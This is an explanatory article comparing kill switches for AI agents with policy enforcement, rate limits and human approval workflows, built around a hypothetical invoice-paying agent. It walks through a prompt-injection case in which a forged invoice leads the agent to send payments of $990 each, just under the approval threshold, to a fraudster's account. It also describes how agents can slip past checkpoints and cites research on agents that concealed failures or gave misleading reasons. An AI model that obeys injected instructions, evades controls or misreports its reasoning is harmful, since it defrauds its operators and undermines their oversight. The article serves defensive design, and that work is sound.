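# Kill switches for autonomous AI agents: a last-resort control compared with policy enforcement and approval workflows

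## What a kill switch for an AI agent is

A kill switch for an AI agent ends or blocks all of the agent's activity at once. An operator uses it when the agent is already misbehaving and ordinary correction has failed or would take too long. Companies that run agents also use controls that allow or block individual actions, such as written rules, caps on speed and approval by a person.

The kill switch comes from industrial machinery, and lawmakers have borrowed both the idea and the name. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (quoted in Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026).

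### The agent and its loop

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over many steps, with little human input. A tool call is a request from the agent to outside software, such as to make a payment, write to a database or send an email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and the code that joins them to the model "scaffolding".

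Definitions of an agent vary. The software developer Simon Willison says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test to choose the 30 widely used agents they surveyed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Each system had to work with minimal oversight, break a high-level goal into steps, change things in the outside world through its tools, and handle loosely specified instructions across related tasks. In practice, they looked for at least three tool calls in a row without help.

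An invented agent that pays a company's supplier invoices illustrates the loop. The survey covers only general-purpose products, so it would exclude this agent, but the loop is the same. The steps below follow *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models.

1. The company's software sends the model its instructions, the text of an invoice and a list of the tools available, one of which makes payments.
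2. The model replies with a structured request, which names the payment tool and gives the supplier, the account and the amount.
3. The company's software reads the request and sends the payment to the bank.
4. The software returns the result to the model, together with the conversation so far.
5. The model either requests another tool call, in which case the software repeats steps 3 and 4, or gives a final answer, and the loop ends.

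A single reply from the model can contain several tool calls, but each is only a request, for example to make a payment. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it, and every control in this field depends on that fact. Ordinary software sits between the model and the bank, and the company can program it to check, delay or refuse requests. The company can also switch that software off without the model's cooperation.

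Some tools, including web search, are an exception because Anthropic runs them on its own servers. The loop may then repeat several times before the customer's software receives anything, so the customer cannot step in between searches. Like most tools, a payment tool would normally belong to the customer.

The loop can start with nobody watching. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms often let a new email or a database change start an agent, and that six of the 30 products then carry out the task without human involvement. An invoice agent could easily work this way, since invoices arrive by email at all hours.

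### From the emergency stop to the kill switch

The kill switch comes from the industrial emergency stop, usually a large red button on or near a machine. In a normal shutdown, the machine finishes or sets down its work and its parts stop in sequence. An emergency stop skips that sequence and halts the machine as fast as possible, even if this damages it, because preventing injury matters more than protecting the machine. Designers make the control easy to see and simple to use so that a panicked operator, or a bystander who has never used the machine, can work it.

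ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must override every other function of the machine in every operating mode, without impairing other protections such as fire suppression. It must hold until a person deliberately resets it. The reset must not restart the machine; a person must restart it separately.

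The standard also requires designers to build the stop so that a decision to use it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The designer works out beforehand what will happen when the machine halts, so that even a panicked operator only has to recognise danger.

ISO's standard for emergency stops requires that a stop create no additional hazards, and it counts protecting machinery and work in progress among the purposes of stopping. A designer may therefore choose gentler braking or a fixed shutdown sequence, and the standard sorts stops into categories on such grounds. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires the device to stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". It treats the normal stop as a separate control and the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards.

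TechTarget, a computer industry trade publication, describes a hard stop that closes an AI agent's network connections, shuts down the software environment it runs in and revokes the credentials it uses to reach other systems. This would end the invoice agent's loop, and the bank would no longer accept the agent's requests.

Most of the ISO requirements carry over easily to software. A company can build one button that overrides everything else and keeps the agent off until somebody resets it. It is harder to ensure that the person pressing the button doesn't have to weigh the effects first. A machine tool stands in one place and its designer can know where each part will come to rest, whereas an agent may be halfway through work in several systems that belong to other organisations. Unless the designer has decided in advance what happens to that work, the person at the button will have to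 think about it and will probably hesitate.

The position of the switch matters as much as its effect. *Can We Stop Malicious AI? (2025)*, which presents a benchmark for kill switches, adopts the principle from industrial practice that the ability to halt a process belongs to the environment it runs in, not to the process itself. TechTarget likewise places the kill switch outside the model's reasoning loop, on the grounds that an agent will ignore a stop command whenever it has the option. The article gives no evidence for this sweeping claim, but the design does not need it. If an agent has gone wrong because its model made an error or because somebody deceived it, a stop that requires the model to read a message and comply relies on the component that has failed.

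The benchmark paper studies a harder case, in which a hostile agent belongs to someone else and a defender can influence it only through what it reads. A company that runs its own agent controls the surrounding software and can stop the loop that keeps the agent running.

People use the term "kill switch" loosely. TechTarget applies it to automatic triggers and to the temporary suspension of a single session, although neither has to end all of an agent's activity. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* defines an AI kill switch more strictly, as one that halts a task before any harmful action completes. That definition is better read as an aim, because a switch that someone presses after the first fraudulent payment has left the bank is still a kill switch.

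Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products they studied. They found none for four products that run autonomously (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). On some business platforms, the only options are to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. The researchers read public documents up to the end of 2025 and did not test the products, so their counts cover what developers have documented, not how well the controls work.

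### Dead man's switch, interlock and fail-safe design

Engineers distinguish the emergency stop from several protections that people often confuse with it, mainly by what triggers each one.

| Protection | What sets it off | On a machine | On the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person acts | An operator presses the red button | A manager cuts off the agent's access to the bank |
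| Dead man's switch | A person ceases to act | A train brakes when the driver lets go of the handle | The agent's permission to pay lapses unless a clerk renews it every hour |
| Interlock | A required condition is missing | A saw will not start while its guard is open | The payment software refuses an invoice that has no matching purchase order |
| Fail-safe design | A component fails | A train's air brakes engage when a brake line splits | The agent cannot pay while it is out of contact with the software that controls it |

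A dead man's switch covers the case where nobody can press a button. However, something other than an attentive person can keep it from triggering. In the Waterfall rail disaster near Sydney in 2003, the driver had a heart attack at the controls and the weight of his body held the pedal down. A clerk would defeat the software version in much the same way by writing a script that renews the agent's permission every hour.

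An interlock acts before anything goes wrong, by keeping a machine from running until it is safe to run.

Any of these devices can be designed to fail safely. An emergency stop button, for instance, normally sits in a closed electrical circuit, so that a broken wire stops the machine instead of disabling the button without warning. TechTarget recommends that agents likewise enter a locked or limited mode if the connection to the kill switch fails. Otherwise, a network fault could disable the kill switch while the agent keeps running.

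### Controls that work without stopping everything

**Policy enforcement** automatically checks each tool call against written rules before the call runs. It is the closest thing in software to an interlock. If a call breaks a rule, the software refuses it and the agent carries on with its other work.

A **rate limit** caps how many actions an agent may take in a given time. Many also allow a burst, meaning that after a quiet period the agent may make a number of calls at once before the steady rate applies.

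An **approval workflow** is a procedure that holds certain actions until a person accepts or rejects them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Staufer and colleagues describe four browser agents (agents that operate web pages on a user's behalf) that ask for confirmation only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

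A **circuit breaker** automatically blocks an agent when a measured quantity, such as its spending in an hour, crosses a threshold. Like a kill switch, it halts work already under way, but no person has to trigger it. Unlike a rate limit, which lets an agent continue at the permitted pace, a circuit breaker keeps the agent blocked until the breaker resets. According to TechTarget, a circuit breaker can stop just the malfunctioning part of an agent, whereas a hard stop ends the whole agent.

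### The invoice agent and the forged instruction

The hypothetical company applies two of these controls to its invoice agent. A rule requires human approval for any payment above $1,000, and a rate limit allows 20 tool calls a second, with a burst of 40. Both appear sensible. Most of the company's invoices are small, and the finance staff want to spend their time on the large ones.

One night a fraudster emails the company a fake supplier invoice. It includes a forged instruction to pay an outstanding balance in $990 instalments to a new account. The model receives this instruction in the same conversation as the company's genuine ones and treats it as part of its task.

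Security specialists call this technique prompt injection, and it works on real products. Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 security researchers found several such weaknesses in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. One allowed an attacker to plant text on a web page that the agent could carry out as a command. The survey lists known incidents or reported security concerns of various kinds for eight of its 30 agents.

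The invoice agent begins sending a series of $990 payments. Each is below the threshold that requires human approval, and the agent stays within its permitted rate. Every payment carries the agent's valid credentials, and the fraudster has not broken into the bank or stolen a password.

Which control should have caught this? And what can the company do once none of them has?

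## Policy enforcement and rate limits, and what they let through

Policy enforcement was the control best placed to catch the forged instruction, because it acts before the bank receives a payment. But the company's only rule applied to payments above $1,000.

A policy check has four steps, which are much the same in research systems and in the free package of controls that Microsoft announced in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (April 2026).

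1. Software between the model and its tools intercepts the tool call before it runs.
2. The software identifies the agent, since a company may run several with different permissions.
3. It compares the call with the rules for that agent. A rule can test which tool the agent has requested and the details of the request, such as the amount and the account.
4. It allows the call, denies it or escalates it to a person.

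mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a technical post on a Microsoft blog, gives the example of an agent that tries to delete a user's record. Its rules forbid it to write to the database, cap it at 100 calls a minute and require two people to approve any deletion within 30 minutes.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user before the money moves.

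The company also has to decide what happens to a call that no rule mentions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. The agent receives an error message with the reason and can look for another way to finish its task. A company can instead set the software to end the run or notify the user. The invoice company had the opposite default and let through any payment that its rule did not cover.

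### Requirements for a checkpoint

A checkpoint protects nothing if a program can go round it or rewrite it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, dealt with this problem on shared computers, where some of the users might be hostile. He proposed a mechanism that checks every request for data or programs against a list of what each user may do. It had to meet three requirements:

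- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must run on every request, without exception.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used these requirements to show why a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, was insecure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but for input and output the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran without that check. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism. With 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too big to test completely, and testers had also broken into it.

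The requirements also apply to agents. According to mosiddi, the toolkit keeps its rules in configuration files that each customer adapts. If the invoice agent could edit those files, the forged instruction might have included a step to raise the approval threshold first. Size matters too, because a small rule is easier to test. Anyone can test a rule about payments above $1,000 with a few payments just above and below that amount. The toolkit also offers a classifier that tries to detect dangerous goals however the request is worded, and nobody can test that on every possible wording.

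Anderson's scheme assumes that the system has already identified its users correctly. In the invoice case the system had done so, but that did not help, because the company's own agent was following a stranger's instructions.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any checkpoint, however well somebody builds it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which ones for monitors that follow a program step by step and end the run if the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has only the steps so far to go on, so it can enforce a policy only under three conditions:

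1. The policy applies to each run by itself, without comparison to other runs that might have happened.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can put it right. In symbols, if P(τ) means that the partial run τ is acceptable, then whenever P(τ) is false, P(τσ) is false too, where τσ is τ followed by any further steps σ.
3. Every violation appears after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property, which in computer science means that some specified bad thing never happens.

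"Pay nothing above $1,000 without approval" is a safety property because a run breaks it at one identifiable payment. "Pay every genuine invoice" is not a safety property because the agent could still pay an invoice next, however long it has waited, so the monitor can never identify a violation and intervene. Schneider gives the similar example of a seller whom a customer has already paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

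Adding a deadline does not solve this. "Pay every invoice within 30 days" is a safety property, since nobody can undo a missed deadline, but a monitor cannot enforce it. The monitor can only stop the agent, which does not keep the deadline from passing. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that no user should wait more than a set number of seconds.

A monitor that cannot enforce a rule can sometimes enforce a stricter one instead, but the stricter rule also blocks harmless runs. In the extreme case, the company could block all payments, which would prevent payment fraud but also stop the company from paying its suppliers.

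Ending the whole run is also a drastic response to one bad request. *More Enforceable Security Policies* extends Schneider's analysis to monitors that can suppress a single action while the program continues, or insert actions of their own. Progent suppresses blocked calls by default and returns an error message.

### The token bucket

The company's other control was its rate limit. Microsoft's *Tutorial 14 — Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* explains that its toolkit sets rate limits with a token bucket, a counter that starts full. Each call normally spends one token, and new tokens arrive at a constant rate until the bucket is full again. If the bucket is empty, the software rejects the call.

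This puts a firm bound on the number of calls. Over any period of t seconds, the agent can spend the tokens that were in the bucket at the start, which cannot exceed the burst, and the tokens that arrive in the meantime, which cannot exceed the rate times t:

*most calls admitted in t seconds = burst + rate × t*

By default, the toolkit allows a standard agent 20 calls a second with a burst of 40, the same settings the invoice company uses. The limit therefore admits 40 + 20 × 60 = 1,240 calls in the first minute. If every call is a $990 payment, the company loses $1,227,600. The toolkit keeps new or untrusted agents in a restricted environment called a sandbox, where the default is 5 calls a second with a burst of 10. That still admits 310 payments in the first minute, or $306,900.

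These figures are upper limits. A language model often takes seconds to produce a reply, so the agent would reach them only by including many payments in each reply. They also hold only if nobody refills the bucket early. When a company promotes an agent out of the sandbox, the toolkit gives it a new, full bucket, so an agent could make 10 calls, be promoted and immediately make 40 more.

Few companies pay 20 invoices a second, and a tighter limit would have reduced the damage. Suppose the company had allowed a burst of five payments, followed by one every ten minutes. Over an eight-hour night, the agent could still make 5 + 48 = 53 payments and lose $52,470. A rate limit slows the loss and gives people time to notice, but the payments continue until something else stops them.

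### The rule that was missing

A rule on cumulative spending would have stopped them. Suppose the company requires approval for any payment that would take the total sent to one account in 24 hours above $5,000. The agent's first five payments bring the total to $4,950. The sixth would bring it to $5,940, so the software holds it for a person to approve.

A monitor can enforce this rule because a specific payment pushes the total over the limit. Basin and colleagues (2012) say that Schneider's monitors can enforce rules that depend on a user's past actions.

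The checkpoint needs a record of earlier payments, and the designs differ in how they supply it. AgentSpec's conditions can use the whole run so far. Progent's rules test only the current call, so earlier calls affect the decision only if a person or a language model changes the rules between steps. The toolkit's policy engine keeps no record, so each request must include the running total. The software must also add each payment to the total as soon as it approves the payment. If it waited for the bank's confirmation, several payments sent at once could all be approved against the same outdated total.

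A token bucket can serve a similar purpose, because Microsoft's limiter lets a company deduct more than one token for a call. If a payment uses one token per dollar, the bucket limits the amount of money spent instead of the number of calls.

The need for such a rule is obvious after the fraud, but rules stop what their writers anticipated, and the finance staff were worried about large payments. A fraudster who learns of the new rule can have the agent send $4,950 to each of ten accounts and collect $49,500. The company can then require approval for the first payment to any new account, which would have stopped the original fraud at the first instalment. That requirement would not stop a dishonest supplier from padding the invoices for an account the company already trusts.

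### How harm gets past a checkpoint

Gaps in a rule set are hard to avoid because one harmful act can take many forms. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including obscure ones. mosiddi warns customers to review and adapt the toolkit's sample rules before relying on them, and not to consider any built-in set exhaustive.

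Actions that are harmless one at a time can also do harm in combination. The invoice agent may need to read suppliers' price lists and email suppliers. If it reads one supplier's prices and then emails them to a competitor, it has leaked a secret through two permitted calls. Schneider's paper includes a rule that forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. This rule would prevent the leak, but it would also block most of the agent's legitimate emails.

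Sometimes the rule exists but the software misreads the situation. Wang and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning his son, when a new employee is also called Bob. The request does not specify which Bob he means. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task requires, such as one that tricks an agent into favouring the attacker's product among several valid options. A fraudster could likewise copy a genuine invoice so closely that the agent's request looks exactly like a legitimate one, and no rule that tests only the request could tell the two apart.

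Misreading can also block good actions. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a language model was asked to write a rule against pouring liquids where they would do damage. Its rule banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant.

Finally, an action may never reach the checkpoint, which violates Anderson's requirement that the mechanism run on every request. If the invoice agent can run its own code and read the bank password, it can pay without using the payment tool. Searches that Anthropic runs on its own servers also bypass any checkpoint on the customer's side. Progent checks only tool calls, so it would not stop a deceived agent from writing a summary that tells a clerk to pay the fraudster by hand.

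### Measured performance

Tests of Progent and AgentSpec, each run by the researchers who built the system, suggest that rules prevent most of the harm they were written to prevent while interfering little with ordinary work.

| System and test | Measure | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo benchmark | Attacks that succeed | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent, ASB benchmark | Attacks that succeed | 70.3% | 3.9% |
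| AgentSpec, robot arm | Risky tasks completed (breaking or dropping objects) | 78.57% | 0% |
| AgentSpec, robot arm | Safe tasks completed | 58.62% | 54.26% |

In Progent, a language model drafts the initial rules from the user's task and proposes changes as tool results come back. Separate software compares the old rules with the new, and a change takes effect automatically only if the new rules allow no calls that the old ones blocked. Any other change needs approval. A forged instruction may trick the model into proposing a new permission, but the agent does not get that permission unless the approver agrees.

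In both benchmarks, the material an agent reads while it works contains hostile instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, office work, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. Shi and colleagues ran both the agent and the rule-writing model on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer agents. The initial rules accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, and on their own they cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

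Even a 1% success rate matters when a fraudster can keep trying. If each forged invoice had an independent 1% chance of success, a fraudster who sent a hundred would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further objections to Progent. Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people often fail to write, and hostile text in a tool's results may cause an update that loosens the rules. The approval step addresses the second objection only if the approver sometimes refuses.

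Wang and colleagues gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. In two categories, the agent's code did not contain that category's flaw. In the other 23, the agent tried to run code 364 times, and the rules flagged 333 attempts, or 91%. Of the 31 misses, 22 involved side-channel vulnerabilities, where code leaks secrets through indirect signs such as timing. The researchers then reviewed the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run as harmless, so about one in six alarms was false.

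Those results probably overstate how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. In a harder test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from a tenth of the cases, and those rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the rest. Some covered only the sensitive files listed in the examples and missed similar ones.

The checks take almost no time. AgentSpec needed one to three milliseconds to evaluate its conditions, while the agents' runs lasted about 10 to 25 seconds on average. Microsoft claims that its toolkit completes 99% of checks in under a tenth of a millisecond.

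Approval takes longer because a person has to respond. Only 6% of Progent's rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, few enough for someone to review carefully. But in their main tests, Shi and colleagues assumed that the user accepts every request.

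## Approval workflows, and why approvers miss things

Users of coding agents approve almost every request. An approval workflow can still bring a person's judgement to a case that no rule settles. Suppose a long-standing supplier sends an invoice for twice the usual amount and names a new bank account. This could be fraud, or the supplier may have had a busy month and changed banks. A rule can hold the payment, but a clerk can phone the supplier to find out, and can refuse the payment before any money leaves the company.

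### How an approval workflow runs

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts an agent's actions into three tiers by their impact and how easy they are to undo.

| Tier | Actions it covers | What happens | Possible use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | The agent proceeds | Reading an invoice |
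| Notify | Medium-risk | The agent proceeds and an operator is aware of it | Changing a supplier's contact details |
| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | The agent waits for a person | Paying a new supplier |

The workflow then runs in five steps:

1. Policy software at the gateway to the agent's tools looks up the action's tier before the action runs.
2. An automatic filter removes anything that clearly breaks a policy, so that people see only the ambiguous cases.
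3. For an action in the approve tier, the software pauses the agent. It sends a reviewer a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run.
4. The reviewer accepts or rejects the action. If nobody answers in time, the software passes the request to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default, which for a payment would normally mean not paying.
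5. The software records who decided, when and why.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a similar checkpoint where the software can also change a request and then let it run, for instance by removing confidential text or reducing a number to a permitted value.

AWS presents its design as good practice but gives no figures on how many harmful actions reviewers catch. Research has found several ways a harmful action can get past a reviewer.

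### Actions that never reach a person

The invoice company sorted payments by amount alone, so nobody saw the $990 instalments. AWS's tiers also depend on whether an action can be reversed. A bank transfer is hard to recover once a fraudster has moved the money on, so AWS's scheme would have required a clerk to approve the small payments too.

For many agents, a rule like this would produce few approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. The figure is approximate because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls from limited context. An agent that pays invoices would have a much higher share of irreversible calls, and a clerk would have to review every bill, genuine or forged.

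Approval tiers can miss harmful combinations of actions, as can rules that test one call at a time. In an example from *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a coding agent reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. A reviewer who sees only the last action may not know where the text came from.

### Frequent requests and automatic acceptance

People who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%.

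Most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful reviewer would have accepted them too, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. However, the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands.

Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

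An automatic reviewer, which uses a language model to check each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Only six testers refused a command that it allowed, so requiring approval from both the tester and the automatic reviewer would have raised the number blocked to 943.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make automatic review the default. The testers were also not protecting their own work, which could matter a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. It found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none, when experts did tasks that matched their real work, so a clerk who guards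 an employer's money may well do better than Anthropic's testers.

Even experts make such errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts gave their own estimates for tissue samples, then made 560 assessments with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 cases (about 7%), and correct advice led them to fix a mistake in another 29. Time pressure did not change how often the advice misled them, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

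Fatigue does not seem to be the only reason approvers miss things. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people who received fewer prompts did not make better decisions. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action and approved 40.3% of the seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that reached them.

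The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because people in the second group saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them. Yan also added participants to that group after random assignment had ended. Some approvals may also have reflected what people wanted. In the group that decided on everything, 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which would do little harm.

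Still, the second group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, putting off most decisions until the assistant was already working. They felt as much in control as the other participants did, but their rules and decisions together blocked fewer out-of-task actions.

### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer can judge only what the request shows. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask "Allow this action?" with no context. Others show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 of the 290 reports the paper analyses.

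The agent's explanation can also mislead the approver. AWS includes the agent's reasoning in the review request, but a deceived invoice agent would repeat the forged instruction's claim that it was settling an outstanding balance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures or gave reasons that did not match what had driven their actions.

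Anthropic keeps the agent's explanations from its automatic reviewer so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or tool results. In tests, the reviewer was worse at catching actions that users had not authorised when it also received that material. The invoice company could similarly protect its clerk by filling in the request from its own records, such as the account on file, the purchase order and earlier payments to the same account.

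But good information does not guarantee a good review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed an automatic check, but the researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, test it and question the agent, yet they failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

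The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, but skill in the programming language did. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, though the groups had only six and seven members. An approver therefore needs time and knowledge of the work, and a clerk who approves payments between other duties may have little of either.

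A better display may not stop approvers from missing things. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### Changes between approval and execution

After a clerk approves a payment but before the software makes it, a colleague may pay the invoice by hand, the supplier may send a credit note, or the agent may change the account number. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

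The company can reduce the risk by tying each approval to an exact invoice, amount and account, and setting an expiry time. The software then checks those details again just before it pays. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, the checkpoint can test whether an earlier approval covers the action the agent now proposes.

That test is hard to apply when the approval was a loosely worded instruction. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automatic reviewer had let through. In most of them, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

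Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. This cuts the number of requests, and people do seem to examine plans. But it also lengthens the time between approval and action. If the clerk approves a plan to pay everything due this week, and the forged invoice arrives the next day, the agent may pay it under the earlier approval. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers assume an agent will follow its plan.

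### The cost of waiting

An agent can't proceed with an action while it waits for approval, and its requests repeatedly interrupt the person who answers them. AWS warns that agents can stall indefinitely if a workflow has no time limits or fallback. The invoice agent works at night, so a payment that needs approval may wait until morning.

Users have responded by approving fewer actions themselves. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports.

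Anthropic also says that business customers who adopted automatic review completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Automatic review may not have caused the whole difference, because the most active teams may have adopted it first. Still, such a figure gives managers a clear reason to drop human approval, while the harm that approval prevents is much harder to count.

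Anthropic found the same tendency among individuals in its earlier usage data. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one continuous stretch of work by the agent.)

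In Anthropic's view, experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The company argues that regulators should therefore not require a person to approve every action, a position that also serves its interests as a seller of agents. The data fit this account, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions were ordinary guidance. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also comes after the agent has started work, so it can prevent harm only if the person acts quickly enough.

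Automatic review avoids most of the waiting, but it also misses things it should catch. Willison agrees that it is better than constant prompts but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, it missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automatic review for all his own coding but checks by hand any work that affects other teams.

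### Whether overseeing erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that human oversight also weakens over the long term, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, but still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. A clerk who has not processed an invoice by hand for two years may no longer notice a supplier's odd payment terms.

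Mitchell and colleagues add that training could reinforce the decline. Developers often use human feedback to train models and judge agents partly by whether users approve of the results. A tired reviewer tends to accept a fluent explanation without checking it. If developers count that approval as a success, training may favour agents whose explanations are confident and easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. They present this loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

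They answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, they reply, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is under way.
- **Better explanations and records will solve the problem.** They agree that these are necessary. But a reviewer needs the same weakened skills to assess an explanation, and a wrong one can increase misplaced trust.
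- **Better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary.** Nobody has shown that this will happen, they say, and training on users' preferences can reward the agreeable answers that discourage scrutiny.

The evidence for lasting harm is the weakest part of the case. Much of it comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing hidden defects than those who seldom did. Their study was small and did not follow anyone over time, so it cannot rule out a gradual loss of skill. They also found that skilled programmers caught more defects, which supports the narrower claim that a company should protect its reviewers' expertise.

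Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, which a company could apply to its invoice agent as follows.

| Remedy | Proposed measure | Possible use at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's | The clerk decides whether a bill is due before reading the recommendation |
| Decision design | Reviewers see related actions together | The clerk sees all payments to one account on a single screen |
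| Behavioural monitoring | Managers track review times and plant known errors | An auditor adds a fake invoice to the queue |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly work without AI | The clerk processes some invoices by hand each week |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Two clerks share the approvals |
| Role design | Reviewers do not benefit from approving | The clerk has no target for the number of invoices paid |

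Grouping related actions would have helped most against the forged instruction. A single $990 payment looks ordinary, but a screen full of them to the same new account looks unusual. However, the clerk would have had to see that screen before the payments ran, and the company's threshold kept the payments out of the queue.

Several of the other measures have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that users may dislike systems designed to make them think harder.

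Planted errors may also keep approvers alert only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds, an auditor would probably have to plant errors often to keep a clerk alert, and every fake invoice adds a request to the queue.

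## How a kill switch differs from the other controls

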